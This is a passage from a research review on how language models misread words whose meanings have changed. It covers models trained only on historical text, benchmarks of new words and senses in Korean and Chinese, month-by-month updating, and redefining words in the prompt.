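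Kocur tested vocabulary more systematically, but with new words instead of new senses. The test had 14 words from the period, such as the Polish for *telegraph* and *rouble*, and 14 later terms, such as those for *smartphone* and *television*. Each one completed a short sentence. Kocur measured surprise in bits per byte, which avoids the problem of comparing models that split words into different tokens:

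bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes in the text

The largest Wieszcz-XIX model scored 0.89 on the period words and 3.95 on the later ones, a gap of 3.06. Bielik, a modern Polish model with about 1.6 billion parameters, scored 1.39 and 1.26, a gap of −0.13. Kocur then subtracted one gap from the other, so that words that were hard for both models would not distort the result:

3.06 − (−0.13) = 3.19

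The 95 percent confidence interval was 2.56 to 3.81. Kocur had used some of the later terms to filter the corpus, which could have exaggerated the difference. A second set of 14 later words, none of them used in the filter, gave almost the same difference for the period-only model.

The test confirms that the model lacks modern vocabulary, but a word like *smartphone* has no older sense that could be confused with the modern one. Sentences about later events provide more relevant evidence. When Kocur prompted the model for the year Poland joined the European Union, it gave 1669 and treated the union as one between royal houses. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

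The model gave a word an old sense where the sentence called for a modern one, which is the opposite of the error that Hegde and colleagues attribute to web-trained models. The probability argument predicts this when nearly all the training text is old, so these examples support the idea that models favour the senses common in their training text. But there were only eight such prompts, and the model had no information about the European Union, so it could hardly have answered correctly.

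Kocur also tested whether models would use old spelling. Before 1918, many Polish writers used the ending *-cya* where later writers use *-cja*. Bielik wrote the later form in 96 percent of cases, and adding a heading to request the Polish of a 1905 newspaper made no real difference. Giving it four real passages from the period lowered the figure to 45 percent. The same passages lowered the period-only model's figure to 3 percent. Examples of period writing therefore affected Bielik's spelling much more than a stated date did, but the test did not cover word meanings.

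Unfamiliar spelling and scanning errors may also explain much of Bielik's difficulty with old Polish. On scanned documents, Bielik scored 1.58 bits per byte, far worse than the period-only model's 1.15. On clean copies of literary works with modernised spelling, Bielik scored 1.11 and the period-only model 1.09. If old vocabulary and old senses were the main obstacle, Bielik should have scored much worse than the period-only model on the literary works too. But the scanned documents were mostly newspapers, so subject matter may account for some of the difference.

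Talkie is the best candidate for a direct test because it has a web-trained twin with the same design. Levine and colleagues do not report such a test. The twin scored lower than Talkie in the comparison by Underwood and colleagues described earlier, but that comparison tested the choice of a whole answer. Researchers could test word senses by giving both models the gold-expedition line and comparing the probabilities they assign to *cheeky* and *homosexual* as explanations of *gay*. Repeating this with recent sentences would show whether one model was simply better at the task.

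Even then, Talkie would still have the problem of undated text. Underwood and colleagues note that its training text, the most recent of which dates from the 1920s, probably contains more from the later decades because publishers were producing more books. They suggest that this is why its writing tends to sound too modern when the target is the nineteenth century.

### The cost in ability

Models trained only on period text do worse than modern ones on most standard tests. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43 percent right and Talkie 56 percent. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller web-trained model from 2019, got 51 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, got 77 percent.

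The tests are in modern English and sometimes require modern knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap between Talkie and its web-trained twin shrank by about half. The two models were already similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. The remaining gap may come from scanning errors and differences in subject matter as well as the age of the text.

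TypewriterLM's developers tried to separate the effect of old language from the effect of old topics. From HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, they kept scenes on fairly timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of these in the style of the 1800s. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 25%.

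| Model | Timeless scenes, modern English | Rewritten in older style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-1900, trained on text from before 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |

The older style made the test harder for both web-trained models and easier for two of the three period-only models. Talkie's small gain was not statistically significant. The second column covers fewer scenes, but the developers found the same pattern when they compared only the scenes that appear in both versions.

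This is fairly direct evidence of retrospective drift, because the modern models did worse when the style became older and the task stayed roughly the same. It is not evidence about word senses, because rewriting a scene changes its grammar and rhythm as well as its vocabulary, and Claude's imitation of old prose may differ from the real thing. Qwen3-4B still outperformed Talkie in the older style, despite having less than a third as many parameters. Models trained only on period text may avoid some modern assumptions, but so far they have had much less general ability.

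The Polish models show the same weakness in their writing. The largest one produces grammatical prose in the style of the period, but the events it describes don't follow logically. In one of its stories, a servant enters a room and then knocks on the door.

### Scanning errors and narrow sources

Nobody published digital text in 1930, so nearly all the text these models learn from had to be scanned. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer software based on language models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents, so Levine and colleagues avoided it and are developing their own system.

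The usual error rates can leave out the worst damage to scanned text. Kocur corrected a sample of 20 scanned passages by hand. In the 11 that were readable, only 0.68 percent of characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair, mostly because the software had run together lines from neighbouring newspaper columns. These errors are especially harmful for learning what words mean, because a model learns a word's senses from the words around it, and in a scrambled passage those words come from a different article.

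The sources are also narrower than the periods they represent. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from one university's libraries and leans towards American publications. Almost four-fifths of the Polish text comes from one digital library in Kraków, and Kocur could not include the Polish National Library's large newspaper collection. As critics of Talkie have pointed out, printed works also leave out many of the people who lived at the time.

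A model trained only on text from one period can misread words if that text comes from narrow sources, even if every document is correctly dated. Speakers may have used slang such as "get gay" far more often than writers whose books are in a university library did. A model trained on those books could learn the "merry" sense of "gay" well but miss the "cheeky" sense.

### Instruction data written by modern models

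Post-training usually requires thousands of example conversations, and modern language models now write many of them. Training a period-only model on such examples could reintroduce the modern language that its developers tried to keep out.

Talkie's developers began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but later used one Claude model to rate Talkie's answers and another to hold conversations with it that became training examples. Claude's rating of Talkie's ability to follow instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. After post-training, Talkie's score in the test on historical events rose from 8.8 to 53.3 percent for events before 1931 and from 0.3 to 0.9 percent for later events. Most of this improvement probably came from learning how to answer a question, but the conversations with Claude could also have passed on some facts.

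TypewriterLM's developers set a stricter rule. Every answer in the training examples had to come from a document published before 1914 and could contain only words from the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as *the* and *this*. The process still used modern models. Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, people checked them, and TypewriterLM then learned from those examples to write questions for almost 288,000 more answers. A language model also filtered the examples.

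The rule seems to have put TypewriterLM at little disadvantage against other period-only models. Its answers won 46.5 percent of comparisons with those of GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that modern models wrote freely. However, the version of TypewriterLM that did best in these comparisons was significantly worse than Talkie at following precise instructions.

Restricting which words a model can use does not fully control their senses. If a source passage contains *gay*, *party* and *men*, a modern model could use those words in a sentence where *gay* has its present-day sense, and the sentence would pass the check. Answers copied directly from old documents avoid this risk, and the developers took some from parliamentary debates of 1853–1864. For the other answers, someone would have to check the meanings of the words as well as whether they appear in the source.

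## Studies of language that changes after training

In 2020 many people whose offices had closed began to describe themselves as "remote", meaning that they worked from home. Fedorova and colleagues found traces of this shift in web text, where their embeddings of *remote* changed most between pages from 2011–2015 and pages from 2020–2021, when the word came to refer specifically to remote work. The C4 corpus comes from an April 2019 crawl, so it contains no text from 2020. A model trained only on C4 might well take "our accountant is remote now" to mean that the accountant has moved far away or become unfriendly.

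This is an imperfect example of prospective drift, because some people already spoke of remote work before 2020. New senses rarely have a sharp starting date, which is one reason few tests cover them.

### New facts, new words and new senses

The pandemic also brought new facts, such as the office closures themselves, and new words, such as *COVID-19*. A model that lacks a fact may give an outdated answer. A new word is at least an unfamiliar string of letters, which signals that something is missing, but a new sense of an old word gives no such signal, and the model already has a plausible wrong meaning for it.

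This problem differs from misreading old text because no weighting of the periods can give the new sense a probability above zero. If nobody used a word in that sense before the training data ended, P(s | w, c, t) is zero for every period in the data, and so is the weighted average. A model has to infer the new sense from the context or get it from outside its training data.

Most time-based benchmarks test knowledge of new facts. Of the eight earlier time-based datasets that *TiC-LM* lists, six draw only on Wikipedia or news articles. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a set of tests on new Korean words, notes that recent language change also includes new words and shifts in meaning. Research on neologisms often combines the two. For example, *From sunblock to softblock* (2026) treats both *yeet*, a new word, and *transformer*, an old word with a new sense, as neologisms.

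### Early measurements on news and tweets

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), an influential early study, compared a model trained on text up to September 2017 with one trained on the same amount of text that included 2018 and 2019. It tested both models on documents from those two years.

| Test documents | Perplexity, training text ends in 2017 | Perplexity, training text includes 2018–2019 | Difference |
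|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 23.07 | 21.38 | 8% |

The gap grew as the test documents became more recent. A model with 60 percent more parameters had lower perplexity overall, but it went out of date just as fast. By late 2019 it did worse than the smaller model trained on recent text. Both models were tiny by current standards, at 287 and 448 million parameters, so this comparison is weak evidence about how far scale helps today.

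The researchers also picked out 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as *Novichok* and *Ardern*, the surname of New Zealand's new prime minister. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its overall figure. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document and 76 the second time, if the first was still within the text the model could use. The model could have copied the word from earlier in the document, so this improvement does not show that it had learned what *Novichok* meant.

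Most of this evidence concerns names and events. A further experiment suggests that outdated word meanings were not the main problem. Lazaridou and colleagues continued to train the older model on new documents as they arrived, and compared the effects of updating different parts of it. Updating only the word embeddings, about 52 million numbers, brought less than half the improvement of updating everything. Updating only 198,000 other numbers, called biases, helped more than updating only the embeddings in all three collections. If changed word meanings had caused most of the loss, new embeddings should have helped more. The evidence is weak, however, because later parts of a model also help determine what a word means in context.

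Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, turned from perplexity to practical tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for eight tasks, using labelled examples from one period, and tested it on others. If S(t′ → t) is the score of a model fine-tuned on period t′ and tested on period t, they calculated

D(t′ → t) = −(S(t′ → t) − S(t → t)) × sign(t′ − t)

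The last factor is 1 when the training examples are newer than the test examples and −1 when they are older. This puts losses in the two directions on opposite sides of zero, so a straight line can be fitted through all the points. The slope of that line is the average loss per time step.

The results depended heavily on the task. F1 scores for identifying a politician's party from a tweet fell by about 7.7 points a year, or up to 40 points over five years, while scores for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review fell by only about a quarter of a point a year. But the tweets had changed in ways unrelated to vocabulary. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the task from changes in language, which they write is hard to do.

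Extra pretraining on unlabelled text from the test period helped the model much less than fine-tuning on labelled examples from that period. So for these tasks, exposure to recent language was not enough to bring a model up to date.

### Updating a model month by month

Retraining a large model from scratch whenever language changes is expensive. *TiC-LM* tested whether a developer could update an existing model instead. The researchers first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then updated it on the next 113 monthly web crawls, one at a time. In the longer runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens.

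Training only on the newest month made the model forget older crawls. Elastic weight consolidation, the method that Hegde and colleagues also used, did not prevent this well enough. Replay, which mixes older text into each update, worked better. If an update in month t uses B tokens, then

tokens from the current month = α × B

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α) × B / (t − 1)

With α at one half and a learning rate that declined over the months, the updated model nearly matched a series of seven models trained from scratch at intervals of about two years. The updated model used 440 billion tokens and the whole series used 1.16 trillion, so updating took 2.6 times less computation.

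The best amount of old text to replay during an update depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics but hurt performance on programming questions and on the manual for PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly. Giving every month an equal share of the training tokens also worked badly over a long run. By the last update, the current month would supply less than 1 percent of the tokens, leaving the model little chance to learn a word sense that had just appeared.

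*TiC-LM* tests how well a model predicts web pages, proper nouns in Wikipedia, answers to technical questions and software manuals. None of these tests targets word senses, so a model could completely miss the new sense of *remote* and still score almost the same.

### Simulating a new sense

Researchers can create new word senses artificially instead of waiting for them to appear. Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, took sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word, and swapped one word for another. "The cat was purring loudly" might become "The chair was purring loudly", as though *chair* had gained the sense "cat".

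Researchers replaced a word in a sentence with another, such as *cat* with *chair*, and measured the distance between the two words' embeddings. The embeddings should be close together if the model relied on context, and far apart if it relied on what it had learned about chairs. The test covered 1,344 target words and three BERT-like models.

Replacement synonyms moved closer to the original word as the sentence passed through the model's layers. For most parts of speech, their final distance was about 0.5 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 is roughly the distance for an unrelated word. Unrelated replacements stayed near the top of the scale in every layer. Periti and colleagues conclude that context has "little or no effect" on how these models represent a word with a completely new sense.

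That conclusion is stronger than this measurement supports. The researchers divided the distances in each layer by that layer's average distance for unrelated replacements, so the scores for such replacements would stay near 1 even if context did pull them closer. They report that their conclusions held with other ways of scaling the distances, which makes the problem less serious. A sentence about a chair that purrs is also a much harder test than real new senses, which tend to grow out of old ones, as the computer *mouse* did from the animal's shape, and appear in more than one sentence.

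The models were also small. The larger Llama 2 did significantly better than BERT at suggesting substitute words that fitted a changed context.

### New words in Korean and Chinese

The most careful recent test of language from after a model's cutoff uses new Korean words. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 of them, dated each by the year it first appeared, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. The 13 commercial models correctly defined 35 percent of the earlier words on average and 11 percent of the later ones. A model can guess the meanings of some later words from their parts.

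Models' knowledge of new words declined gradually around the training cutoff more than it stopped abruptly. Five models followed over time could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words from their own cutoff year. A new word occurs in few documents, so a model may not learn it even when the training data includes it.

One example sentence raised the average for later words from 11 to 31 percent. The researchers also let three models search the web. The table gives the percentage of correct definitions for 46 words that were too recent for all three.

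| Model | Word alone | With one example sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 41 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 41 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15 | 17 | 52 |

Search therefore closes much of the gap for new words, but not all of it. For nine of the 46 words, none of the three models gave a full definition under any condition tested, except that an example sentence made two of the nine clear. The sample is small, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better.

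Kim and colleagues left out old words with new senses, on the grounds that it is hard to date when a new sense became established, whereas anyone can look up when a new string of letters first appeared. Search may also help less with new senses, because there is no obvious reason for a model to look up a familiar word such as *remote*. One error of this kind in the study involves the Korean term for "TACO trade", which contains an acronym that is easily mistaken for the established word with the same spelling.

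*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 4,759 Chinese expressions, including 850 old words with new meanings. One example is the phrase for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 defined 55 percent of these words correctly, and Kimi-K2.5, the best of 18 models, defined 67 percent. Both did slightly worse on entirely new words.

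The models did far better when asked which of four sentences used the word in its new sense. GPT-5.1 was right 96 percent of the time and Kimi-K2.5 98 percent. But the other three sentences all used the ordinary sense, so a model could find the answer by picking the odd one out. The small model Gemma 3 4B chose correctly 91 percent of the time, although it could define only 19 percent of the words. Choosing correctly is therefore not evidence that a model understood the new sense, but it is still useful, because a model that can tell a word is being used oddly has grounds to look it up.

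Zhao and colleagues did not sort the expressions by date or by each model's training cutoff. Many of the expressions may have been in the training data, so the scores cannot show how well models handle senses that arose after training.

### Supplying the new meaning in the prompt

A user who knows about a new sense of a word can define it for the model. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a one-line instruction such as "letter means mouse" changed a model's predictions. After phrases like "The cat chased the tiny gray", the probability of the redefined word rose from 0 to 59 percent on average across 870 word pairs, while that of the ordinary completion fell from 18 to 2 percent.

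In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave new meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns, for example by defining the word for "programmer" as "apple", and had nine models translate whole sentences into English. The models used the new meaning in 75 percent of answers when it came from a different category from the original, such as fruit instead of occupations, and in 80 percent when both meanings came from the same category and fitted the sentence equally well.

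The rate varied widely between models. In the first experiment, it was 25 percent for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, an older small model, and 98 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Within each family of models, the larger one followed the definition more often. So a definition in the prompt can close most of the gap in a capable model, at least when the user knows one is needed.

Familiar words were somewhat harder to redefine. Models adopted the new meaning for 71 percent of the most common words and 79 percent of the least common. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) also found that a word's old associations interfere with a new definition given in the prompt. If a prompt defines *doctor* as "forest", the association with *hospital* can still compete with the new meaning. This matters because words that gain new senses are often common ones.

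Models can also rely too much on a definition. When Wu and colleagues told models to ignore the new rule, the models still followed it in 60 percent of answers. A warning that *remote* now means "working from home" could therefore make a model misread a remote village. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered use of the new meaning to 57 percent overall, but the drop was much larger in sentences that favoured the familiar meaning (from 64 to 39 percent) than in those that favoured the new one (from 86 to 75 percent). Tentative wording therefore seems better for a word with two current senses, because it made the models rely more on the sentence.

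### Moderation tools and new insults

A missed new sense could do the most harm in moderation tools. People who want to get an insult past a filter have a reason to choose a harmless-looking word, and young people's slang changes quickly. Hegde and colleagues cite earlier work on slang and on Generation Alpha's online language as signs that fast-changing language can undermine such tools, but they did not test this themselves. Like most studies described here, theirs applied detectors to text written before those detectors existed.

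A proper test would need posts written after a tool's training cutoff, labeled by people for whether a word was used as an insult. It would also need harmless uses of the same word from the same months, since a tool that flagged every use would catch every new insult. HALTT, the list of words that have turned from neutral to derogatory, shows what the material might look like, but most of its words gained their insulting senses too long ago to be new to a current model.

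Moderators could put a list of new insults in the prompt. The translation experiments suggest that this would help a model catch more of them, but that it might also read ordinary uses of the words as insults. Here, too, moderators should probably label each word as one that *may* be an insult.

### Forward prediction by models of old text

Models trained on old books offer another way to study how models handle language that changes after training, because the later text already exists. When Hegde and colleagues trained a model on books from 1750–1799 and tested it on sentences from 1950–2000, perplexity was 27 percent higher than on the model's own period. This figure comes from the test set of words whose connotation had stayed the same, so a good deal of the increase must come from new subjects, names, spelling and style.

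The researchers report that prediction deteriorated more for words whose connotation had shifted. This difference is more relevant than the 27 percent figure, but it does not isolate the effect of changes in meaning. As with forgetting, the words that shifted may be rarer, and a word's connotation can change while its sense stays the same.

Levine and colleagues gave Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. They measured the surprise of each description in bits per byte and grouped the results by decade. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

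This test is even weaker evidence about word meanings. The descriptions all come from one modern feature, so an entry about 1850 and one about 1950 are in much the same English. They differ mainly in the people, places and inventions they mention. Talkie would assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite launch because the event was unknown in 1930, whether or not *satellite* had changed its sense.

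The clearest example of a prospective misreading is still from Kocur's Polish model, which interpreted "European Union" as a union between royal houses. What the phrase refers to has actually changed, and the error is visible in the model's answer. A larger set of such sentences, each containing a word with a well-documented later sense, would test prospective drift more directly than perplexity can.

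### How the two directions differ

Developers can scan and date more old text and add it to the training data, and historians can check a model's interpretation against period dictionaries. For future usage, developers can at best notice a new sense soon after it appears.

Herman, in *Automatic Detection of Word Sense Shift from Corpus Data*, describes one way to do so. The method sorts the occurrences of each word into senses according to the words around them, then follows each sense over time. One of its measures is

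share of sense s in period t = uses of s in period t / all uses of the word in period t

A sense whose share rises steadily is a candidate for a dictionary update. Herman applied the method to about 12 billion tokens of English news from May 2023 to May 2025. In lists of the 100 strongest candidates, one annotator found 22 to 28 interesting changes. Many of the rest were noise, such as spam or changes in which websites the corpus covered. Herman chose not to use large language models because they might miss emerging senses.

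Even a good detector needs enough examples of a new sense to establish a trend, and these take time to accumulate. Two years of news may be enough, but a model released at the start of that period would have lacked the new sense throughout.

Some remedies that help a model read old word senses do not help it with new ones. Giving the model a date can bring out an old sense it has learned, but cannot supply a sense that emerged after training. Training only on old text makes prospective drift worse. A model like Talkie may be well suited to a novel from 1900, but it has missed almost a century of later change.

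Updating a model with recent text can make it less likely to recognize old word meanings. In the earlier worked example, old text made up 3 percent of the corpus, and the model gave the old sense a probability of 0.69 when a passage had strong cues to its date. If a developer doubled the size of the corpus with modern text alone, the old share would fall to 1.5 percent and that probability to about 0.55. Replay could prevent this if the replayed text included old books as well as old web pages. The replayed text in *TiC-LM* went back only to the crawls of 2013.

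Definitions are the most promising remedy for misreadings of both old and new meanings. A prompt could quote Mutschmann's entry for *gay* or a note on the new use of *remote*, and a model that can search could look for either. Old meanings have an advantage because good dictionaries have had decades to record them. But the experiments with definitions used invented meanings, and those with search used new Korean words. How much either method would help with an old novel is still untested. The model or its user would also first have to suspect that a familiar word meant something else.
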